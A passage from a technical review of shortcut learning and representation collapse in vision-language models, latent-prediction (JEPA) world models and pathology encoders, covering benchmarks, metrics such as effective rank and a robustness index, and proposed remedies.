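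| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 50% | 91% |

NegCLIP lost little on other tasks, with ImageNet accuracy falling from 75% to 72%. In the control, ordinary fine-tuning made the model better at the proxy objective but less sensitive to word order. The share of COCO pictures with a correct caption ranked first rose from 50% to 59%, while both order scores fell by about ten points.

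The results for individual relations give reason to doubt NegCLIP's fix. Its accuracy rose from 58% to 97% on "sitting on" and from 47% to 99% on "wearing", but stayed at 50% on "to the left of" and "to the right of", which make up almost two thirds of the cases, and fell from 56% to 29% on "behind". NegCLIP may have learned partly to recognise odd sentences, since "the shirt is wearing the man" sounds wrong whatever the picture shows, while "the dog is to the left of the tree" sounds just as natural with the nouns swapped.

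### A test that needs no picture

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how well two text-only models could do on such tests without seeing the images: Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. Each model chose the caption it scored higher. On ARO's attribute test, Vera got 82.6%, while the best of 17 CLIP models got 63.4%. On the COCO order test, the grammar checker got 74.3% and the best CLIP model 44.9%. On nine of ten tasks from three benchmarks, at least one text-only model beat every CLIP model.

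The benchmark was therefore also a proxy with a shortcut. This weakens the evidence from high scores such as NegCLIP's, but not from low scores such as CLIP's, because CLIP did badly even though the wrong captions could often be identified from their text alone.

To remove the shortcut, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible false captions, and checked by hand that each was false. They then discarded cases until each of the two text-only models scored the true caption higher in only about half of those left. The resulting benchmark, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 cases, in which the false caption replaces, swaps or adds an object or property, or replaces a relation. The filtering balances only the two cues these models measure, so others may remain.

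On false captions made by the older swapping rules, NegCLIP scored 94.4% and a CLIP model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 68.8%. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, they scored 75.3% and 70.8%, so NegCLIP's lead shrank from almost 26 points to less than five. People scored 99.5%. Another variant, trained with false captions that contained "no" or "not", rejected 99.5% of such captions in testing but scored no better than the model with ordinary fine-tuning on swapped captions.

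NegCLIP's training objective allows the text encoder to lower the loss without comparing captions with images. The false captions match no image, so the encoder can move every odd-sounding sentence away from all images.

### Planted identifiers

With ordinary captions, it is hard to tell how much an encoder leaves unlearned once it has found an easy way to match images to captions. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added an easy way deliberately. They gave each picture in Flickr30k and COCO its own number, pasted it across the top in handwritten digits and appended it to all five captions, leaving everything else unchanged. They then used these pairs to fine-tune CLIP and to train a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch.

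When the numbers were present during testing, both models achieved perfect retrieval. Without them, VSE++ matched almost nothing, so it had learned only to read the numbers. CLIP did worse than before any fine-tuning, so it had lost features it started with.

Two controls support this reading. Adding numbers to only the images or only the captions did not harm CLIP and harmed VSE++ only slightly, which rules out the mere presence of digits as the explanation. Bleeker and colleagues also drew the numbers at random from limited ranges, and wider ranges caused larger drops in performance, much as additional random bits did in image-only training.

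They tried two remedies. The first, *latent target decoding*, adds a second task in which the model must use the caption's vector to reconstruct the vector that a separate, frozen language model gives the same caption. This should force the text encoder to keep the caption's content. The second, implicit feature modification, is Robinson and colleagues' method for making the features currently in use less effective for matching. The table gives retrieval scores on data without numbers. Each score is the sum of six percentages, so the maximum is 600.

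| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | Numbers and latent target decoding | Numbers and implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

Latent target decoding and implicit feature modification both recovered between a quarter and roughly half of the lost performance for CLIP, but only latent target decoding worked for VSE++. This is probably because implicit feature modification weakens one feature without supplying another, and a model trained from scratch has no other features to use.

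Bleeker and colleagues also offer a proof that InfoNCE never yields the best representation when a picture has several captions. If one caption mentions a red car and another a car on a street, the encoder can match the first without representing the street. The proof assumes that the encoder discards whatever it does not need to match the current caption, although nothing in the loss requires this. The experiment is stronger evidence, though real captions lack perfect identifiers. The closest natural equivalent is a list of the things in a picture, which is often enough to pick it out of a batch.

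### Composition and negation in 2025 and 2026

CLIP models still show the weakness in later tests. *CompoSET* (2026) compares models on ten benchmarks, including its own. The table shows results on five of these benchmarks for three models: the original CLIP in its L/14 size, the same network trained on two billion image-text pairs from the public LAION collection, and a network more than twice as large trained on the same pairs.

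| Benchmark | Guessing | CLIP L/14 | L/14, LAION | H/14, LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompoSET | 16.7 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Winoground (same words, different order) | 16.7 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 10.5 |
| What's Up (spatial relations) | 16.7 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| ColorSwap | 16.7 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 32.0 |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 82.5 |

A guessing rate of one in six fits a strict scoring rule, under which a model must match two pictures and two captions correctly in both directions. A bag-of-words model would be expected to score below that rate. If it gives both captions nearly the same vector, the picture closer to one caption is also closer to the other, so the model gets one of the two matches wrong.

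New training methods help somewhat. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains over CLIP of 21.9% on ARO's order tests and 14.4% on its relation tests, but only 8.3% on SugarCrepe. The SugarCrepe figure is the most trustworthy of the three, since text-only models can solve much of ARO.

CLIP's vectors may record which property belongs to which object even when CLIP fails to match images with the right captions. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested this with linear probes. On CLEVR, a set of artificial scenes of simple shapes, the probes were 96% accurate. On encoders deliberately trained as bag-of-words models, the probes reached 66% for images and 85% for text. These results suggest that CLIP's encoders do represent which property goes with which object, at least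 in simple scenes, but that the similarity between image and caption makes little use of it.

Negation is a more severe case. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), CLIP chose the right statement about a photograph 82% of the time when it was affirmative and 3% when it was negative. For a picture of a dog with no cat, the correct statement might be "the image does not include a cat." A model that ignores "not" gives a higher score to a false statement that mentions the dog, such as "the image does not include a dog." This explains why CLIP scored far below chance.

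Captions rarely state what a picture lacks. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of captions like those used to train CLIP contain a negation. *Know "No" Better* (2025) uses language models to generate more captions with negations, and reports that models handle negation better after fine-tuning. Even so, *HANCLIP* (2026) describes many modern models as close to chance on queries that depend on negation. Its method raised one CLIP model's score for retrieval with negated captions from 326 to 362 out of 600.

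Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues argue in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) that retrieval scores cannot reliably show whether a model understands negation. They also found a direction in CLIP's vector space associated with negation, and could make CLIP respond to negation by adjusting the vectors at test time, without further training. CLIP seems to encode some information about negation that its image-text matching does not use, as it does with properties and objects.

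### Loss, data and scale

One explanation, which *DisCoCLIP* (2025) recounts, is that encoders ignore word order because they are trained on web captions, which are often written without regard to it. The scarcity of negation in captions supports this view, as does the ColorSwap result, in which the same network scored four times as high after training on a different and larger collection.

Scale alone has helped much less. Hsieh and colleagues tested four models trained on between 13 million and 13 billion pairs, with larger networks for the larger datasets. Accuracy on replaced objects rose from 56.9% to 95.5%, but accuracy on swapped objects rose only from 50.8% to 65.0%. The largest of all 17 models, with 2.5 billion parameters, got 62.2% on swapped objects. This fits the calculation for the horse and the grass, in which adding more captions of the same kind doesn't change the reward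 for word order.

The evidence for blaming the loss comes from the planted numbers. The captions were as informative as before, but the models stopped learning from them once the numbers were enough to match images with captions. However, InfoNCE rewards any feature that separates the captions in a batch. It does not penalise attention to word order, but word order almost never separates the captions in random batches. The problem therefore comes from the loss and the data together, and changing either can help. Adding reordered captions changes the data but can introduce a new shortcut, while adding a second objective can reward learning content that matching does not need.

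BLIP and X-VLM, which combine contrastive training with other objectives, offer some support for the second option. They scored 88% and 87% on ARO's attribute test, compared with 83% for Vera without the images, so plausibility alone probably doesn't explain their scores. But the two models also differ from CLIP in their training data, and both did worse than CLIP on the order tests.

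## Latent prediction that discards what it should encode

Latent prediction models, which researchers often call joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), predict the representation of a hidden part of the input. Because the model also produces that representation, it can make the task easier by making the representation simpler, even by giving every input the same vector. A contrastive encoder can also leave out most of what a picture shows, but it can't give every input the same vector because it has to pick a match out of a batch.

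### A constant encoder has zero loss

The loss in latent prediction is zero if the prediction and the target are the same constant vector for every input. A squared error cannot be negative, so this useless solution is a global minimum. Even small steps towards it lower the loss. For example, if a model compares two representations directly, halving the length of every vector cuts the loss to a quarter, although the vectors still distinguish the same inputs.

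Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, observed collapse in a small experiment. They trained one encoder for images and another for class labels, with a loss that pulled each image's vector towards the vector of its label. On both handwritten digits and small photographs, accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined, while the loss kept falling and the label vectors drew closer together. In their simplified mathematical model, collapse happens only if some examples cannot be matched consistently with their labels, for instance because of labelling errors. Without such examples, training keeps the classes apart, even though the constant solution still exists.

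*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes two forms of the failure. In *complete collapse*, the encoder maps all inputs to nearly the same vector. In *dimensional collapse*, the vectors differ but occupy only a few of the available dimensions. For example, if an encoder outputs 128 numbers per input but all its vectors lie along one line, a linear classifier effectively receives only one number per input.

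### What the safeguards rule out

Negative examples prevent complete collapse, since a constant encoder can only guess which candidate is the match. But an encoder can still learn a few easy features in place of all the others, as the image encoders did.

BYOL and its successors instead combine a stop-gradient with a second network for the targets, whose weights $\bar\theta$ slowly follow the encoder's weights $\theta$:

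$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

with $m$ close to 1, for example 0.996. Yao and colleagues point out that a stop-gradient, which holds the target fixed during each training step, changes the path of training but not the loss, so the constant solution still scores zero. When they added one to their digit experiment, along with a small linear layer, accuracy stayed high for all 200 passes through the data and the label vectors remained apart. The final loss was higher than in the run that collapsed. They warn that rare collapses can still occur, especially in longer training.

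VICReg (2022) penalises collapse explicitly. Its variance term penalises output coordinates that vary too little across the batch, as they do in a constant encoder. Its covariance term penalises correlated coordinates, as in an encoder whose coordinates all repeat the same information. But any feature can supply the required variance. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) examined three widely used pretrained image encoders on pictures of a maze and found that the direction of greatest variation mostly reflected the background and layout. An encoder trained on top of such features may keep the background only because it satisfies the variance term.

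LeJEPA replaces these measures with one constraint on the whole distribution of vectors, which should form an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud equally wide in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun justify this shape by comparing two encoders that capture the same features with the same total variance, one of which spreads the variance unevenly over the dimensions. They prove that a linear probe trained on the uneven vectors depends more on which training examples it sees. They enforce the shape by projecting the vectors onto many different lines and testing whether the values along each line follow a Gaussian. With this constraint they needed neither a stop-gradient nor a second network, and a large model reached 79% linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

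The constraint rules out complete and dimensional collapse, but it covers only the overall distribution of vectors, not which vector each input gets. An encoder trained on video could assign each video a random vector from a Gaussian distribution and use it for every frame. The next frame's vector would be perfectly predictable, but the vectors would contain no information about what moves. According to *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), such a solution is always available when the constraint covers only the overall distribution. Degenerate representations can therefore satisfy Balestriero and LeCun's constraint, which is the flaw they criticise in older safeguards.

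### Effective rank as a health check

A falling loss can accompany collapse, so researchers check for collapse separately. Besides the linear probe, they often use *effective rank*, a measure that Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007. It estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses. One stacks the vectors into a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

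$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one is ten times as large as each of the other three, the effective rank is about 2.2. If all the vectors are identical, it is 1. Effective rank does not change when every vector shrinks by the same factor, and it does not depend on what information the dimensions encode.

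Turgut and Rueckert (2026), in *Breaking Feature Collapse in Self-Supervised Time Series Encoders*, measured the effective rank of encoders for signals such as heart recordings. These encoders learn to rebuild hidden stretches of the signal, which rules out a constant representation, but the vectors for different stretches were very similar and used only part of the available dimensions. Turgut and Rueckert added a latent-prediction loss and a term that pushes the vectors of different recordings apart. In a matched comparison, the new encoder had a higher effective rank and scored 5 to 7 percentage points higher in classification with only five labelled examples per class.

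Their finished models do not follow this pattern. The new encoder has a lower effective rank than the older encoder of the same size (62 against 68) but a higher average accuracy (70.1% against 67.7%). Effective rank can reveal that a representation uses very few dimensions, but it is a poor guide to which of two encoders is better when neither appears to have that problem.

### Graph-JEPA: one vector per category

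*When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, an August 2026 preprint by Rabby and Auer, describes an encoder that passed both health checks but learned nothing useful for the task it had trained on. Rabby and Auer represented each of 57,903 scientific papers as a small graph, with nodes for its claims, method, results, evidence and implications. A frozen language encoder turned each node's text into a vector. They then trained a version of Graph-JEPA, a latent-prediction method for graphs, to predict the representation of a paper's claims, method or result from the rest of the paper.

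A linear probe on the trained encoder identified a paper's field, out of 488, with an accuracy of 0.871. The effective rank was between 18 and 47, out of a possible 128. For a direct test, Rabby and Auer used the model's prediction as a search query and ranked the corresponding passages of all 57,903 papers by similarity to it. They scored the results in bits:

$$B = \frac{1}{N} \log_2 N! - \mathbb{E}[\log_2 r]$$

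$N$ is the number of candidate passages and $r$ is the rank of the right one. The first term is the average of $\log_2 r$ for a random ranking, so guessing scores 0. Graph-JEPA scored 0.00, while a model that always ranks the right passage first scores the maximum of 14.379.

Three controls showed that the task itself was easy. They ran on slightly more papers, with a maximum of 14.385 bits. Averaging the original vectors of a paper's other passages, with no training, recovered 14.281 bits. BM25, a standard keyword search, recovered 14.335. A predictor trained on the frozen text vectors, which training could not simplify, recovered 14.220. The text therefore contained the necessary information, and the test could detect it.

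Rabby and Auer explain the failure by proving that an encoder with one vector per category has minimal loss. The proof has three steps:

1. The target network is a slow copy of the encoder, so once training settles, the two compute the same function.
2. Let this function give one vector to all claims, a second vector to all methods and a third to all results.
3. The predictor's input includes the kind of passage that is missing, so the predictor can output the right one of the three vectors every time. The loss is zero for every paper.

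An encoder that gives every paper its own vectors can also reach zero loss, provided the rest of a paper determines the missing passage. The two encoders have the same loss but differ by the full 14.4 bits. This *per-category collapse* is partial, since the categories remain distinct, and it is hard to spot with a test for constant output.

The measurements fit the proof. An encoder with three vectors can produce predictions with an effective rank of at most 3, and the measured value was 1.9. The candidate passages had an effective rank of 18, so they looked healthy when checked alone. In the trained representations, the kind of passage accounted for 99.61% of the variance and the individual paper for 0.39%. In the original text vectors, the kind of passage accounted for 0.40% and the paper for 86.05%, though Rabby and Auer measured these with a different language encoder. The probe presumably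 succeeded because a classifier, unlike a similarity search, can magnify small differences.

But the proof does not fully account for the failure. The model's loss was about 3.3 times the variance within categories rather than zero, so training had not reached the minimum that the proof describes. In a simulation, the measured shares of variance accounted for 11.0 of the 12.8 bits lost, leaving about 14% unexplained. It is also unclear whether training removed the differences between papers or failed to build them up, because one of the rank measures was already low before training.

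### The repair and what it measured

Most of the usual safeguards and adjustments made no difference. Rabby and Auer recovered 0.00 bits whether they added a VICReg penalty on the targets, combined nodes in other ways, or changed the encoder's depth. Rescaling the input vectors to emphasize differences between papers raised their effective rank but not the score. Adjusting the finished representations gained at most 0.4 bits, because thousands of nearly identical queries produce nearly identical rankings under any transformation of the space.

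InfoNCE with negatives from the same batch also scored 0.00. Rabby and Auer attribute this to mixing claims, methods and results in the same batch, which lets a model reject many negatives just by recognising the kind of passage. This explanation seems incomplete, because in a batch of 300 passages divided evenly among the three kinds, knowing the kind reduces the loss only from 5.7 to 4.6, and telling the papers apart would reduce it much further.

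Their repair subtracts from each target the average vector for its kind of passage, so that knowing the kind no longer helps predict the target, and trains with InfoNCE. It recovered 14.377 of 14.379 bits. A shorter run with the same setup recovered 14.359 bits, but this fell to 0.307 bits when they replaced InfoNCE with squared error and changed nothing else, even though the training loss was only $1.9 \times 10^{-25}$.

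The subtraction contributed very little. In the same series of runs, InfoNCE without it recovered 14.289 bits, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.00 bits in the first series. A better learning-rate schedule added 1.3 bits in the later runs, too little to explain the gap. The experiments support the view that the squared error with a learned target was at fault, but they do not establish why negatives failed at first.

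The repaired score also failed to measure what it was supposed to. Rabby and Auer wanted to know whether the model had learned the structure of scientific reasoning from the links between nodes. But their software drew these links by rule. For example, it linked the method to the result in every paper that had both. The links within a paper therefore follow entirely from which nodes it has and add no information. Averaging the text vectors from the language encoder used for the repaired model, with no graph and no training, recovered 13.865 bits, or 96.4% of the maximum. Across ten training runs, the retrieval score had no reliable relationship with a separate probe for reasoning, and the run with the lowest retrieval score did best on that probe.

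They considered a different target, predicting whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. About 26% of the contradicting entries were exact duplicates, including one filler string that appeared 3,031 times, so a model could do well by recognising stock phrases. When the links to be predicted stayed in the graph, a probe also got a perfect score from the type of link alone. With those links hidden, it did no better than simply comparing text similarity.

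The study is one group's preprint and uses a single collection of papers. Its version of Graph-JEPA reached an accuracy of 0.686 on a standard molecule dataset, compared with the original's published 0.874. The proof of zero loss does not depend on these experiments, but it remains unknown how often real models end up in per-category collapse.

### World models that store the background

In video, whatever stays the same is easiest to predict. This matters for *world models*, which predict what will happen after an action. A planner can use such a model to try many sequences of actions, then carry out the one whose predicted result is closest to a goal image. Closeness is measured by the distance between representations, so the planner cannot aim for anything the encoder leaves out.

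Sobal and colleagues identified the problem in 2022, in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. According to *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026), latent prediction handled visual noise well when the noise changed at every time step. When the noise stayed fixed throughout a sequence, the encoder could represent the noise and ignore the moving objects. A fixed background is perfectly predictable within a video and differs between videos, so it can also supply the variance that the anti-collapse terms require.

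Karmann and colleagues tested this on three simple computer games. They trained several encoders and used powerful nonlinear probes to check whether the representations contained each object's position or state. In the table for Pong, an error of 0 means a probe recovered a feature exactly, and 1 means it did no better than guessing the average.

| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|
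| Untrained | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel (Gaussian constraint) | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| SMWM (inverse dynamics) | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

LeWorldModel, which uses LeJEPA's constraint, encoded the slowly changing scoreboard but lost the ball and bats. An untrained network with random weights represented all three fairly well, so training removed the information. In a game where a dinosaur jumps over cacti, LeWorldModel's error for the dinosaur first fell to about 0.1 and then climbed back to 1.0. The training loss did not reflect this. Balestriero and LeCun had found that LeJEPA's loss closely tracks probe accuracy on ImageNet, but this evidently does not hold for moving scenes.

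Tuning the settings was enough for Pong, where it cut LeWorldModel's average error from 0.658 to 0.061. It helped much less with the dinosaur game, where the error was still 0.282, and hardly at all with a golf game, where it was still 0.760.

The other two encoders in the table use different remedies. An *inverse-dynamics* term trains a small network $I$ to work out the action $a_t$ from two consecutive representations:

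$$L_{\text{inv}} = \| I(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \|^2$$

The encoder must represent whatever the action changed, because a static background contains no information about the action. In Pong, the player controls only the bats, and SMWM encoded only the bats. The method also needs recorded actions.

MotionJEPA predicts visual change instead. It subtracts each frame from the next, which cancels anything static, and encodes the resulting difference image as a vector $d_t$. A small network $P$ must then predict this vector from the representations of the two frames:

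$$L_{\text{diff}} = \| P(z_t, z_{t+1}) - d_t \|^2$$

The target is again learned and could collapse, so Karmann and colleagues apply the Gaussian constraint to $d_t$ as well as to the image representations. MotionJEPA used the same settings for all three games, and its error stayed below 0.1 for every feature.

### Planning against changing backgrounds

Planning fails when the background dominates, as expected from the probe results. Karmann and colleagues added a wood-textured background to four simulated control tasks, using a different piece of the texture in each episode. The table shows the average success rate of plans covering 25 or 50 steps.

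| Training method | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| LeWorldModel, constraint also applied over time | 41.7% | 31.9% |
| Inverse dynamics | 77.2% | 59.3% |
| MotionJEPA | 81.8% | 70.3% |
| MotionJEPA with inverse dynamics | 86.4% | 71.6% |

Inverse dynamics does much better here than its Pong result would suggest, probably because these tasks mainly involve things the agent controls. For 25-step plans on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, it beat MotionJEPA 83.6% to 78.4%.

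The same failure occurs with real recordings, without an artificial background. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on DROID, a collection of robot videos whose scene, lighting and objects change between episodes. Differences between episodes accounted for 75% of the variance in its representations, compared with 28% in a simulated task with an almost constant scene. Without an inverse-dynamics term, the planner did no better than a robot arm that never moves. With the term, its plans came closer to the paths of human operators, though no robot carried them out.

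Discarding fast-changing features can be useful. H-JEPA stacks several world models, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, the upper levels kept its position but lost its leg pose, which is hard to predict far in advance and irrelevant to the route. The lowest level still encoded leg pose, which the robot needs to walk. Using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. A version whose levels all shared one representation achieved only about half as much, so the abstraction itself helped.

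Even when an encoder keeps the moving objects, storing the background can cause problems. Toso and colleagues studied DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen, pretrained image encoder. It succeeded 80% of the time in a maze task, but its success rate fell by up to two fifths when they changed the background colours at test time. The maze and the agent's movements stayed the same, so the planner's additional failures must have come from the representation.

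Their remedy, JEPA-Bisim, adds a trainable encoder on top of the frozen one. For two states with representations $w$ and $w'$ and recorded actions $a$ and $a'$, it minimises

$$\big( \| w - w' \| - \gamma \| T(w, a) - T(w', a') \| \big)^2$$

where $T$ predicts the next representation and $\gamma$ is a constant below 1. States should thus be close together if they lead to similar futures, whatever their backgrounds. Giving every state the same vector would again make this loss zero, so the method needs a variance requirement, which Toso and colleagues relax in directions dominated by the background.

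In the maze, JEPA-Bisim succeeded 78% of the time, and its performance did not fall under the background change that hurt DINO-WM most. Training DINO-WM on randomly recoloured backgrounds reduced its performance drop under that change to 22%. On PushT with little training data, JEPA-Bisim succeeded 36% of the time on the original background, compared with 48% for DINO-WM. It kept more of its performance when the scene changed, averaging about 33% success over five changes, compared with about 25% for DINO-WM. JEPA-Bisim depends on good pretrained features, since training its image encoder from scratch made it much less robust.

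### Velocity that a single frame cannot show

Some information is missing from the target before training starts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, point out that most of these world models predict the representation of a single video frame, and a sharp frame shows the positions of objects but not their velocities. A photograph of a pendulum at its lowest point is the same whether it is swinging left or right, so any encoder must give both cases the same vector. A predictor that sees only this vector and the action must then make the same prediction for both, however large the network is or however long it trains. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two outcomes.

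On four benchmarks, linear probes on the released LeWorldModel encoders explained 94 to 98% of the variance in position but none of the variance in velocity. The proof predicts this for single frames. It does not explain why probes on two or three consecutive frames also failed to recover velocity, since two positions are enough to calculate an average velocity. The probes may have read positions too coarsely to detect small movements between frames.

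The proposed remedy, TI-JEPA, keeps the representation of the current frame and adds a second vector computed from the changes between recent frames. The model must predict both. In three simulated tasks that required the agent to stop at a goal, TI-JEPA ended closer to the goal than a model given only the current frame, by 55% with a pendulum, 64% with a pole balanced on a cart and 23% with a rolling ball.

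The remedy looks better when measured by these distances than by success rates. TI-JEPA had the highest success rate only on the cart task, at 20%. On the pendulum task it succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 52% for a recurrent predictor, which carries a memory from one frame to the next. It did not improve planning on PushT, one of the standard benchmarks.

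## Pathology encoders that recognise the hospital

The effects of stain, scanner and preparation look much the same all over a slide of human tissue, like the fixed background of a video, but they differ between hospitals. Encoders trained on slides learn to recognise these effects along with the disease.

### How slides get a signature

A laboratory makes a digital slide by preserving a piece of tissue, cutting a thin section, staining it purple and pink with two dyes and scanning it. Every step varies between laboratories. A scan can exceed 10 billion pixels, so software cuts it into tiles a few hundred pixels wide and feeds them separately to the encoder, which turns each tile into a vector. Researchers can use these vectors to train a classifier, for example to detect tumours, with far fewer labelled slides than they would otherwise need.

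Most recent pathology encoders are trained with DINOv2, the method also used to train the photograph encoder of the same name. The encoder learns to produce matching representations for different crops of the same tile and to predict the representations of hidden patches. All crops of a tile share the same stain and scanner traces, just as crops of a photograph share the traces of one camera, but a tumour may appear in only some of the tile's crops.

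Colour accounts for only part of the hospital signature. In *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify a tile's hospital from an encoder's frozen vectors. With the encoder UNI, the classifier chose correctly among 13 hospitals for 67.5% of breast cancer tiles. After stain normalisation, which recolours all tiles to a common standard, accuracy was still 50.0%.

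### The robustness index

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) measured whether ten public encoders group tiles more by cancer type or by hospital. The encoders were Phikon, Phikon-v2, UNI, UNI2-h, Virchow, Virchow2, Prov-GigaPath, H-optimus-0, Hibou and EXAONEPath. The 2,000 tiles came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive, and covered five cancer types and five sources, some of them tissue banks rather than hospitals.

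Their *robustness index* looks at the $k$ tiles whose vectors lie closest to each tile's own:

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(y_{ij} = y_i)}{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(c_{ij} = c_i)}$$

Here $y_i$ and $c_i$ are the cancer type and hospital of tile $i$, and $y_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ are those of its $j$-th nearest neighbour. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the equality holds and 0 otherwise. De Jong and colleagues used $k = 50$.

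Take a breast cancer tile from hospital A and only five neighbours:

| Neighbour | Cancer type | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colon | A |
| 2 | Breast | A |
| 3 | Colon | A |
| 4 | Breast | B |
| 5 | Colon | A |

Two neighbours share the tile's cancer type and four share its hospital, so the index for this tile is 2/4, or 0.5. A classifier that takes the majority vote of the neighbours would wrongly predict "colon", and the three colon tiles all come from hospital A. If a better encoder replaced two of them with breast tiles from hospital B, four neighbours would share the cancer type and two would share the hospital. The index would rise to 4/2, or 2, and the classifier would predict the correct cancer type.

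Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only encoder above 1. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Even an encoder that produced random vectors would score about 1, because two tiles drawn at random from this collection have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a hospital. The index measures the balance between information about cancer type and information about hospital, not how much of either the encoder captures.

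An encoder that predicts cancer type more accurately can therefore have a lower index. A linear classifier on Phikon-v2's vectors identified the hospital for 99.3% of tiles and the cancer type for 83.0%. For UNI2-h, which has the higher index, the figures were 96.0% and 75.4%. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the hospital signature helps to predict the cancer type. Another possible reason for Phikon-v2's higher accuracy is that its training data included TCGA slides.

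Only breast and colon cancer had tiles from all five sources, so the test of whether errors follow the hospital used those two. When a nearest-neighbour classifier got a tile wrong, one in five of the wrongly matched neighbours would come from the tile's own hospital if the hospital made no difference. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. Pathologists don't need help telling breast from colon, so these errors are better evidence of how the encoder arranges tiles than of the mistakes it would make in the clinic.

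Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) revised the index in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. They also built PathoROB, a benchmark with data from 34 medical centres, and found robustness deficits in all 20 encoders they tested. The revised index ignores neighbours that match the tile in both diagnosis and hospital, or in neither. The score is the fraction of the remaining neighbours that have the same diagnosis as the tile but come from another hospital. The tile in the table would score 1/4 and its improved version 3/4. Scores now run from 0 to 1, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

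Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that many tiles have no neighbours with the same diagnosis from a different hospital, or with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals, only 10 to 46% of tiles counted towards an encoder's score. Their alternative finds the five nearest tiles of each kind for every tile, then compares the average distances. Even for Virchow2, the best encoder by this measure, 12.9% of tiles were at least as close to tiles with the wrong diagnosis from their own hospital as to tiles with the right diagnosis from elsewhere.

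### The same network with and without labels

Lin and colleagues tested whether label-free training causes encoders to recognise the hospital. They trained two small encoders with the same architecture on the same TCGA tiles from 27 cancer types, one with DINOv2 and the other with cancer-type labels. They then trained classifiers to predict the source hospital of tiles from five other cancer types.

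| Training | Lung tiles, 12 hospitals | Kidney tiles, 8 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| With cancer-type labels | 68.4% | 80.9% |

Labels made the hospital harder to identify, but most of the signature remained. It may have remained partly because some hospitals supplied TCGA with more of one cancer than another, so recognising the hospital also helps to predict the label. The comparison includes no diagnostic accuracy for either encoder, so it cannot show whether the weaker signature made diagnosis more reliable.

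For diagnosis, the nearest evidence comes from CONCH, a pathology encoder trained to match images with text. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers on data that linked hospital to diagnosis, then reversed the link for testing, a severe test described below. Accuracy in telling two types of lung cancer apart fell from 93.3% to 90.2% with CONCH, but from 94.3% to 79.6% with UNI. Text about a tissue image rarely mentions the scanner, so training to match image and text gives little reward for recognising it. But CONCH also differs from UNI in its training data. On lung tiles, the hospital could be identified more often from CONCH's vectors than from those of Virchow, which did much worse in the reversed test. How well a classifier can identify the hospital from an encoder's vectors is therefore an imperfect guide to how much that information harms diagnosis.

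A control by Grisi and colleagues also suggests that training on unlabelled slides often strengthens the hospital's signature relative to the signal from the disease. An encoder trained with DINOv2 on ordinary photographs had a robustness index of 0.56 on Camelyon, higher than that of 12 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

### When the signature does harm

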